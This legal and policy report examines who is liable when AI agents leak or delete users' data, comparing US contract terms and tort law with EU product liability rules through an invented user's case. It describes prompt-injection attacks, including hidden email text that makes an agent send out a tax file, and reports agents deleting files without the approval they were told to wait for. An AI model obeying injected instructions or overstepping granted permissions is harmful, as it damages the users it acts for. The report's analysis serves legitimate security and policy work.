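# Who should be responsible for user safety when AI systems can read personal data and run commands

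## What these systems can reach, who builds them and how users are harmed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out steps it chooses itself, such as reading mail, editing files, filling in web forms or running commands on a computer. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next question, an agent keeps working until it finishes the task or needs an answer from its user. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts and whose data and computer it can reach. Large technology companies began putting agents into browsers and apps in early 2025. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw, released that November, quickly gained users.

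An agent is of little use without access to its user's data and computer. In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), Genasci Smith, Wu and King write that an agent may ask for login credentials, financial and health records, message histories and live control of the machine. An agent that holds several of these can infer things its user never disclosed, they write, such as money trouble or immigration status. Access also makes errors more harmful. A model that only writes text can write something false or offensive. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that once the same model can reach files, email and a terminal (the window in which a computer takes typed commands), its failures have effects outside the text. For example, it could send a message or empty a folder by mistake.

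Who should answer for the message or the folder is hard to settle, partly because several organisations usually have a hand in one agent.

### From a request to a command

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained network that takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around it, which gives the model its instructions, passes on its tool calls and enforces permissions. Tools are the services and programs the model can use, such as a mailbox, a calendar or the command line. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach there. The same agent has access to different data on a company laptop than on a private phone.

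*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, shows how the parts work together by tracing one request through Codex, the company's coding agent. A user types a request to add a diagram to a project's readme file. The harness, a program on the user's own machine, puts that request at the end of a much longer text and sends the whole text to the model. The text also includes standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder.

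The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, here a command that prints the readme file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. With the file now in its input, the model may request another command, perhaps one that changes the file. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool request, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

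The model never accesses the disk directly. It proposes a command in text, and the harness either runs or blocks it. In Anthropic's products, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Someone might let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Under "always allow", actions run without waiting for the user, so the remaining safeguards are the model's own judgement and any sandbox the harness provides, which is a restricted environment that limits the files, networks and commands an agent can reach.

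Whatever the agent reads ends up in the same text as the user's instructions. Codex ranks the items it sends to get the model to give more weight to the developer's rules than to lower-ranked material. The ranking guides the model but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and this causes most of the problems with hostile emails and web pages.

According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other sources, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside data and services, have to enforce their own limits.

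### Who controls which part

The organisation that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it is the model developer. The deployer builds the model into a product, or puts an agent to work, and sets its access and safeguards. A component supplier provides a tool, skill, connector or piece of protocol software that someone adds to the agent, often by way of a marketplace, a site or registry from which users and deployers install such things. The usual division of control looks like this:

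| Part | What there is to decide | Who usually decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How it is trained, including how well it resists hidden instructions | Model developer |
| Harness | Standing instructions, approval rules, sandbox, records of what the agent did | Deployer |
| Tools | What each tool does and how much access it asks for | Deployer for built-in tools; component supplier for added ones; marketplace for what it lists |
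| Environment | Which computer, accounts and folders the agent can reach | User, or the user's employer, within the choices the deployer offers |

One company can fill several of the roles in the table. Anthropic is a model developer because it trains the Claude models, and a deployer because it sells the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It also created MCP, the protocol through which other firms' tools connect, and maintained it before handing it to a foundation. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Anthropic released MCP without a built-in way to check who may do what, and left developers to add one. Later versions included one but kept it optional.

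*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among providers. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied the model, the harness and the hosted computer the agent worked on. For Breeze, HubSpot's set of agents for business customers, OpenAI supplied the models, HubSpot supplied the harness, and the customer filled in the templates and chose which actions needed approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the customer can see everything the other contributes.

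Someone who installs the open-source agent OpenClaw at home, connects it to a model and decides what it can access is doing much of a deployer's work without a deployer's staff. Codex, whose harness is also open source, lets users run it with any compatible model. Even when OpenAI supplies both the program and the model, control over a single request is split. According to Bolin, the server sets the highest-ranking message, while the program on the user's machine supplies the tools and the other instructions.

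Who controls the harness matters because changing it can change what a given model does. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report for the United Nations University, Liu cites an early result in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems in a standard coding test when it answered in one go, and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. The test measured programming and did not directly test the safety of anyone's mail, but the result makes it hard to argue that a product's behaviour is settled once the model leaves its developer.

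Staufer and colleagues conclude from this layering that accountability is divided among so many parties that no single one is clearly responsible. They read public documents and wrote to the companies, but did not test the agents or follow any dispute over a loss. Their conclusion is a fair description of how firms build these products, but it does not settle whether a court would also struggle to identify a responsible party.

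### Three routes to harm

In a **prompt injection** attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, document, calendar entry or email, to make it act against its user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the security company Barracuda on phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as the usual bait for human readers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar instructions that researchers at Google and the security firm Forcepoint found on ordinary web pages in spring 2026.

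Finds like these show that attackers are trying. Whether an attempt works depends on the model and the safeguards around it, and test results vary widely. Established products have had vulnerabilities. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes flaws that the firm Capsule Security found in the two companies' agent platforms, which let an outsider extract confidential company data through a public web form. Both companies have since issued patches.

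**A malicious or faulty component** can harm users from inside the system. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline, a coding agent, on npm, a public registry of software packages. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a second agent with full access to the system. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the exposure lasted about eight hours, the rest of the package was unchanged, OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the release delivered no malicious code. Even so, users had not chosen to install OpenClaw. In this case the agent's own package was altered, but added skills can carry the same danger, and some are malicious from the start.

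**The agent's own mistakes** can harm users without any attacker. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to renumber pages and lost the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. In another case, from February, a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted them without waiting.

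"The agent's own mistake" is an imprecise description because the fault may lie in the model or in the harness. For example, when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and other harnesses do much the same. An early instruction to ask before deleting anything is lost if the shorter version omits it. To the user, the agent appears to have disobeyed, whether the model or the harness was at fault.

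One of these routes can also lead to another. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a security blog's account of how the attacker got Cline's credential. An AI bot that sorted bug reports had followed an instruction planted in the title of one. About 4,000 downloads of the altered package followed. By that account, a prompt injection against one agent produced the tampered component that reached another agent's users, who had never dealt with the bot.

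### Ana's case

An invented case will serve as a running example. Ana, a self-employed designer, uses an agent to handle her mail and files. A deployer sells her the agent, which runs on another firm's model. She has added a skill from a marketplace, which is a small package that equips the agent for a particular job, in this case writing invoices.

Ana receives an email containing text she cannot see. The agent reads the email, sends her tax file to a stranger and deletes a folder containing private photos worth 2,000 euros and client records worth 3,000. The stranger uses the tax file for identity fraud, which costs her another 5,000 and brings her total loss to 10,000 euros.

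The model followed the instructions in the hidden text, and the deployer's product had no sandbox. The skill had requested more access than it needed, and Ana had earlier clicked "always allow".

### Three senses of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for Ana's loss can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are often answering different questions.

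One question is who had a duty to prevent the harm, which depends on the tasks each party had before anything went wrong. *LLM Platform Security* (2023), a study of the plugins that OpenAI once offered for ChatGPT, described plugin developers as building and hosting the plugins, the platform as reviewing them and running the store, and users as choosing which to install and looking after their accounts. This division sets out everyone's routine work but does not settle who pays when a plugin that has passed review leaks a file. Assigning a task also does not ensure that anyone performs it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) left open which rules could get deployers to check their systems properly before and after release. Anthropic concedes that its defences against prompt injection are no guarantee and asks customers to think carefully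 about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. This is sound engineering advice, but Anthropic has a stake in how much of the task falls to the customer.

Another question is who has a duty to pay. The law may require proof of carelessness (negligence) or impose the duty without it (strict liability). The party that pays need not be the one that could have prevented the harm. For example, an employer commonly pays for damage done by a careless van driver, even if its training and vans were good.

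There is also a duty to explain, which means keeping a record of what the agent did and handing it over when something goes wrong. This duty can apply even to a party that did nothing wrong and owes no compensation. In Ana's case, the record would have to show which text the model received, which command it proposed, whose permission allowed the command and which component ran it. Of the 30 agents in the index, ten gave detailed traces of their actions and six gave summaries. Twelve had no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Without a trace, a user in Ana's position may be unable to show who neglected a duty to prevent, and a duty to pay that depends on fault would then be of little use to her.

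### What a precaution is worth

A duty to prevent harm cannot be a duty to do everything conceivable. An agent that asked before every step would be safer, and nobody would use it. Lawyers and economists therefore need some way to say how much care is enough, and the best-known one comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping an attendant on board (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless when

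B < P × L.

As the rule is now usually stated, a party must take a precaution when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. In an invented example, a sandbox costs a deployer 20 euros per user per year. Without it, each user has a 1% chance per year of losing 10,000 euros, which is an expected loss of 100 euros. If the sandbox halves that chance, it prevents 50 euros of expected loss, so the deployer must provide it, but would not have to if it cost 60 euros.

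The barge owner in Hand's case was claiming damages, and the court had to decide whether the owner's own carelessness should reduce them. So the test can be applied to a victim's conduct as readily as to a company's.

The test is harder to apply when several parties could each have taken precautions. Suppose the model developer could also halve the chance of harm through extra training that costs 30 euros per user. Without the sandbox, the training would reduce the expected loss by 50 euros and pass the test. With the sandbox already in place, the expected loss is only 50 euros, so the training would reduce it by 25 euros and fail. Each party's duty therefore depends on what the others have done. A court that considered each party in isolation could find both careless for omitting their precautions, even though only one precaution was worth buying.

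In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a different approach, which assigns the loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the example, that is the deployer, at 20 euros compared with 30. A party that knows it will bear the loss has a reason to buy the precaution, and no court has to work out what the right precaution would have been. But the party can act on that reason only if it knows of the danger. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore asked instead who is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

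The numbers are mostly missing for agents. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, but this count of products doesn't measure a user's yearly chance of loss. Private photos have no market price. The cheapest precaution may also differ between losses, even in the same accident. A backup like the one that rescued Baude's lecture notes would have restored Ana's photos and client records for a few euros a month, but it would not have helped with the tax file, which a stranger already had.

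## Where contracts and American law leave the loss today

Ana clicked through a contract with her agent's deployer before the agent opened any email. If that contract resembles the ones American companies now use for agents, she bears nearly all of her 10,000 euro loss. A court can refuse to enforce parts of such a contract, but Ana would still have to win under tort law, the law of wrongful harm, which judges developed mainly for physical injury and property damage.

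### What users agree to

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes for them, and they accept that an action may contain errors or differ from what they intended. Anthropic applies these terms to Claude Code and Claude Cowork on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. They can do this with a draft letter, but they can't check a deletion until the folder is already gone.

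OpenAI revised its wording in November 2026. Its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what an agent does and shares on their behalf. Users must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task, by giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing its actions and messages. Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot (2025) make users "solely responsible" for the agent's actions and all their consequences. The terms also describe Copilot as for entertainment only, a line Microsoft plans to change, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

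Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has a specific clause in its *Terms of Service* for users who let Cursor run code without asking first. They accept every risk of doing so, including data loss and security holes, and must arrange the safeguards, testing and monitoring. This setting is the closest equivalent to Ana's "always allow". A court would probably enforce this clause more readily than one covering all actions, because Anysphere promises to label the feature clearly and the user has to switch it on.

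All four companies provide their services "as is", which excludes the promises of quality that the law would otherwise read into many sales. Anthropic expressly excludes promises of security and privacy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) excludes any promise that content will be secure or that it will not be lost or altered.

The terms protect users even less when a loss comes from an added tool. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for losses from outside services and integrations. OpenAI may review the apps that connect to ChatGPT but takes on no duty to do so. It tells users, in capital letters, to add only apps they know and trust, after reading each app's terms and privacy policy. Anysphere makes no promises about extensions. Under terms like these, the deployer would owe Ana nothing for a fault in her invoice skill, and she would have to seek compensation from whoever wrote it.

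Some contracts also require users to cover the company's losses, a promise called an indemnity. Anthropic's is broad and extends to legal fees and any claim related to how the user uses the service or what the service does. Read literally, it would have required Ana to pay Anthropic's costs if the folder's client records had leaked and a client had sued the company. Microsoft asks for a similar promise. OpenAI asks for one only from businesses, and Anysphere's mainly covers misuse, breaches of the terms and claims about what the user typed in.

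In return, OpenAI promises business customers who buy its models or enterprise product that it will cover intellectual property claims over the output, unless they disabled or ignored its safety features. So a vendor can take on a risk it does not fully control when customers want that protection badly enough, but no such promise covers a consumer's leaked or deleted data.

Even business contracts usually make the customer responsible for checking the agent's work. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, disclaims all liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for what follows when a customer accepts output or fails to review it. A large customer can try to negotiate, but a self-employed designer with a monthly subscription can't. In a June 2026 analysis of liability for agents, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz advises that deployers can ask vendors to cover harm from unauthorised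 actions or privacy violations, while vendors can insist on human oversight as a condition.

### The cap against a 10,000 euro loss

Each of the four companies caps the total a user can recover. The amounts below assume a hypothetical price of 20 or 200 dollars a month and a user who has subscribed for at least a year.

| Company | Limit | At $20 a month | At $200 a month | If free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
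| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $120 | $1,200 | $100 |
| OpenAI | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $240 | $2,400 | $100 |
| Anysphere | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $120 | $1,200 | $100 |
| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 if free | $20 | $200 | $10 |

If a dollar is worth about a euro, Ana could recover between 0.2% and 2.4% of her loss on a 20-dollar plan. A cap of six months' fees would cover all of it only if she paid about 1,667 dollars a month.

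Ana might not get even that. Anthropic first excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones, and then caps any liability that remains. OpenAI excludes indirect losses and lists lost data among them. Microsoft excludes losses from using the service in a non-personal capacity, which would exclude Ana's 3,000 euros of client records. The Microsoft figures come from a May 2026 copy of its general services agreement. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the version in force since 30 September lists no change to the limit.

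The contracts also limit where and how users can bring claims. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, though new users have 30 days to opt out and anyone may still go to small claims court. It also bars class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. Microsoft requires its American users to arbitrate too. Anysphere lets users sue in court, but only individually, in two Texas counties, and within one or two years depending on the claim. Class action bans matter when each user has lost a few thousand dollars, because an individual case that size rarely recovers enough to pay a lawyer and a technical expert.

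These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and California law allows a good deal. Under section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, a contract cannot excuse fraud, deliberate injury or a violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot cap its damages for deliberate injury either. California courts generally do let people sign away claims for ordinary carelessness, except for services of great public importance such as hospital care. They do not let a company escape liability for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. They can also strike out a term as unconscionable if it is grossly one-sided and the user had no real choice about accepting it. To get past the cap, a user therefore usually has to show either something worse than ordinary carelessness or an unusually unfair contract.

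Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that contracts between vendors and deployers do not bind consumers, but Ana is still bound by her own contract with her deployer. Anthropic and OpenAI both extend the liability limits in their terms to their suppliers. If Ana's deployer has copied that clause, the model developer can rely on the same 120-dollar limit, even though Ana never dealt with the developer.

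### What a user would have to prove

If the cap doesn't apply, Ana's most flexible claim is negligence. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent before release, monitored it, kept humans involved and responded to incidents. The firm also expects the standard to rise as practices mature, so a court might find light oversight of an agent reasonable now but careless in a few years.

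An unsettled standard makes it harder to prove that someone breached it, as University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026). Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful, so plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Usefulness matters because American courts reserve one main form of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and one factor they weigh is the activity's value to the community. An assistant that sorts mail is unlikely to count as abnormally dangerous.

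Anat Lior of Drexel University is more hopeful about proving fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, Lior told Axios, a court may infer fault from the event itself without examining the software. The comparison fits an agent that deletes a folder after its user told it to ask first. It fits prompt injection less well, because the event alone doesn't show whose part failed. A criminal has intervened, the model has followed text it should have ignored, and several companies' safeguards have let the command through.

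A plaintiff can also sue under product liability law, arguing that the agent's design was defective, for example because it took high-stakes actions without human approval. California courts find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, which dates from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then justify the design. Many other states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. Ana could point to a sandbox as an obvious alternative.

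She could also claim a failure to warn. The deployer would reply that its terms warned her of errors. Ana could answer that a designer would not learn from "actions may contain errors" that her assistant can follow instructions in a stranger's email. She would also have to persuade the court that a better warning would have changed what she did, which is harder because she clicked "always allow" to stop the product's prompts.

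Lawyers often call product liability strict, which is accurate for manufacturing defects, where one item leaves the factory different from the rest. In practice, claims about design and warnings are much closer to negligence claims, so they do not contradict Calo's forecast.

All of this assumes that an agent is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines a product as tangible personal property, along with other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have split over software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product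 claims proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, but its reasoning suits agents rather well, because a command that empties a folder is hard to describe as the expression of an idea.

### Why lost data and money are hard to recover

A user can prove carelessness or a defect and still lose because of the economic loss rule. It generally bars recovery in negligence or product liability for purely financial losses unless a person was injured or other property was damaged. If a faulty heater burns down a house, the owner can sue the manufacturer in tort for the house. If the heater merely stops working and the owner loses a week's rent, the claim belongs in contract, subject to the contract's limits. The usual justification is that the buyer and seller could have divided that risk in the price. This justification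 is weak when a consumer faces fixed terms, but courts apply the rule to consumers too. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court used it to reject a homeowner's claim that the bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify his loans.

The rule most directly threatens Ana's claim for the 5,000 euros she lost to identity fraud, because that loss is purely financial. For her photos and client records, the question is whether files are property that someone can damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), where customers had complained that an AOL program damaged their data and software, a federal appeals court held that these were not "tangible property". The dispute was over the wording of an insurance policy, so the ruling does not settle the question in tort. A deployer's lawyers would still cite it and add that Ana's disk works.

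The rule has exceptions that vary by state. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals had stolen the records of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used them to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the employees sue for negligence, because the employer's duty to protect data it had collected and stored existed apart from any contract. The stolen data and the fraud closely resemble those in Ana's case, but she chose to connect her mailbox, while UPMC's employees had to hand over their data to get a job.

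### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In Ana's case, the deployer could not argue that the model sent the tax file on its own and that nobody was therefore at fault.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes AB 316 more broadly, as barring the argument that the AI itself caused the harm. The word "autonomously" makes the statute narrower. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The deployer can blame the model developer's training, the developer can blame the missing sandbox, and both can blame Ana's permission. AB 316 doesn't divide the loss among them. It also creates no new right to sue and doesn't change the caps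 or the economic loss rule.

AB 316 may have ruled out a defence that few defendants would have won with anyway. When a Canadian airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong answers about bereavement fares, the tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable without any such statute. AB 316 still saves Californian plaintiffs the cost of litigating the point. It also covers anyone who "used" AI, so Ana could not raise the defence if a client sued her over the lost records.

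### No test case yet

No American court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a user's suit over an agent that leaked or deleted their data, and no widely reported suit of this kind is pending. Axios lists a dozen suits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, and others by patients against health insurers, but none like Ana's. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz doesn't discuss one either. A small claim could easily have escaped notice, and a dispute that ended in arbitration would probably leave no public record.

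The closest cases are only partly helpful. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied screening software to employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' legal agent. The ruling suggests that a plaintiff can bring claims against a supplier, not only the deployer. But the applicants were outsiders, and their claims rested on discrimination law, which has no economic loss rule.

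The airline's passenger was at least a user, but that chatbot spoke for the airline, while Ana's agent acted for Ana. Under the law of agency, a person is responsible for what an assistant does within the authority they gave it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects settings and permission toggles to serve as evidence of that authority, and "Always allow" would then count against Ana. If a human assistant had mailed the tax file to a stranger, Ana could at least have sued the assistant for carelessness, but she can't sue software.

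### Ana's claim in an American court

Suppose Ana lives in California, pays 20 dollars a month and has accepted terms like Anthropic's. The stranger who used her tax file is clearly liable, but Ana almost certainly can't collect damages from them, so she sues the deployer.

She has a good case that the deployer was careless, because leaving out the sandbox fails Hand's test on the invented figures used earlier. The deployer can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable when the industry publishes warnings about it. She still needs a record of what the agent did, and her case may fail if the product kept none.

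If she proves all this, the court will reduce her damages by her own share of the fault. Suppose it assigns her 30% of the fault for giving blanket permission and not having a backup, and accepts her valuation of the files. The amount she recovers then depends on the cap and the economic loss rule.

| What the court decides | Ana recovers | Ana bears |
|---|---|---|
| The cap holds | 120 | 9,880 |
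| The cap fails, but the economic loss rule blocks the fraud loss | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| The cap fails and every loss counts | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The first row is the most likely, because a missing sandbox looks more like ordinary carelessness than gross negligence. The other rows also overstate how much she would end up with, since American litigants usually pay their own lawyers and a court may put little value on private photos.

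California's privacy statute might let Ana overcome both obstacles for the tax file. It lets residents recover actual losses when a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes certain unencrypted records, such as a name with a social security number, and residents can't waive that right by contract. Ana would have to show that the deployer is large enough for the statute to apply, that it was responsible for securing a file in her mailbox, and that an agent tricked into sending the file counts as a security failure. The argument is plausible but untested, and it wouldn't cover the deleted folder.

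Her claims against the others are weaker. The model developer can point to the missing sandbox and perhaps to the deployer's cap. The skill's author asked for more access than an invoice tool needs, but that matters only if the extra access helped the agent reach the tax file or the folder. Even then, the author may be a hobbyist who gave the skill away under a licence with no warranty.

The practical choice is probably small claims court. In California, individuals can seek up to $12,500 there, and lawyers generally cannot appear for either side, which solves the problem of cost. But Ana would have to explain prompt injection to a judge in a few minutes, without an expert, while the deployer's representative would only have to show the judge the contract's liability cap.

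## How European law divides the duties

The liability cap would probably decide Ana's case in California, but a court in the European Union would not have to apply it to all of her losses. Two EU laws could give her compensation. The Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers harm from the mishandling of personal data. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Regulators enforce these duties, and neither law gives users a claim for compensation.

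### Software becomes a product

The EU's first product liability law dates from 1985, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces it, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer and must pay for covered harm caused by a defect, even if it developed the software carefully.

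The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products from "after 9 December" and the old law covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording in May.

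A directive takes effect through national laws, and a user generally can't sue a company on the directive alone. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania were the three of the 27 member states that had finished putting the directive into national law by about August 2026. Twelve had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

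The start date matters because many agents are already on sale. They stay under the old law unless a later change is large enough to make them new products. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can be such a change. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and make the product more dangerous. A deployer that swaps in a new model every few months could argue that it foresaw the swaps. A chat assistant that can run commands for the first time looks much more like a new product. In this example, Ana's agent first went on sale after the start date.

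### Who counts as a manufacturer

Ana's deployer is a manufacturer because it developed the agent, and it would be one even if it had only put its name on another firm's agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point to French companies that resell agents under their own brand, and adds that the Directive does not make them pay for money an agent loses.

The model developer can be liable too. The Directive defines a component as any item integrated into a product or connected to it, including a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that the agent reaches over the internet fits that definition. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, which means Ana can claim the whole covered loss from either one and leave them to divide it between themselves. If the fault lay in the agent's design,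 the developer has a defence and would point to the missing sandbox.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable as well. A marketplace is liable only if it led an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product, and then failed to name a responsible company within a month.

A firm that substantially modifies someone else's agent and then sells it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. This rule would apply to a company that removed the approval prompts from an existing agent and resold it, but not to Ana, who added a skill for her own use and didn't supply it to anyone.

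Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive when its developers supply it non-commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Someone who installs a non-commercial open-source agent at home may therefore have no manufacturer to sue over a faulty harness, and would have to show that the model was defective.

### What Ana can claim and what she must prove

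The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A laptop used for both work and private life is covered, but data with any professional use is excluded because lawmakers feared too many claims. The Directive therefore covers Ana's private photos but not her client records. If she had put some of the photos in her portfolio, the deployer would argue that those were professional data too. Leaks and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own.

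A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so terms telling users that "actions may contain errors" would help the deployer much less than in California. The court must also consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they lose concentration. A deployer can easily foresee that some users will click "always allow" after the fortieth prompt. In the deployer's favour, the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. The deployer could also argue that the public can't expect complete immunity from prompt injection when no company offers it. Ana's stronger argument is that the agent let one successful injection reach all her files.

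Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks hopeless for prompt injection, because the weakness is already known, even though it has no complete cure. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether.

Ana still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the deployer to disclose relevant evidence. If the deployer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned or didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ana only needs to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The Directive's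 preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The deployer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the victim, so the 120-dollar cap does not apply to the photos. The attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the deployer owes. Ana's own fault can reduce that amount, even to nothing, and a court could count her blanket permission and lack of a backup as fault.

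### The skill Ana installed herself

A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if it integrated or supplied the component, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. The Directive's preamble says that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component. But it also gives the example of a company that sells a smart television as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another firm's website. The television maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker.

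Whether Ana's deployer controlled the skill would probably depend on how it presented the skill. If it advertised an assistant that writes invoices and offered the skill in its own store, the television example fits well. If she found the skill on an independent site and copied it into a folder, the deployer did not control it. Many cases will fall between these two. A deployer that approves each skill before listing it looks more like it has consented, which gives companies an awkward reason not to vet skills.

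Ana can claim from the author of a skill outside the deployer's control, provided that the skill is itself a product. A free skill from a hobbyist would probably fall under the open-source exemption. Many skills are also little more than written instructions for the model, and the Directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that printing harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. Instructions that make an agent act resemble a program more than a newspaper column, but no court appears to have decided whether they count as a product.

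The deployer may still be liable for harm that involves a skill outside its control. A court judging whether the agent is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it. An agent that grants every skill whatever access it requests could itself be found defective.

### The AI Act's three roles

The AI Act divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer of that system. The Act uses "deployer" differently from this report. A company that builds an agent and sells it under its own name, like Ana's deployer, is a system provider under the Act. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, unless the use is purely personal. Ana uses her agent for work, so she is a deployer under the Act.

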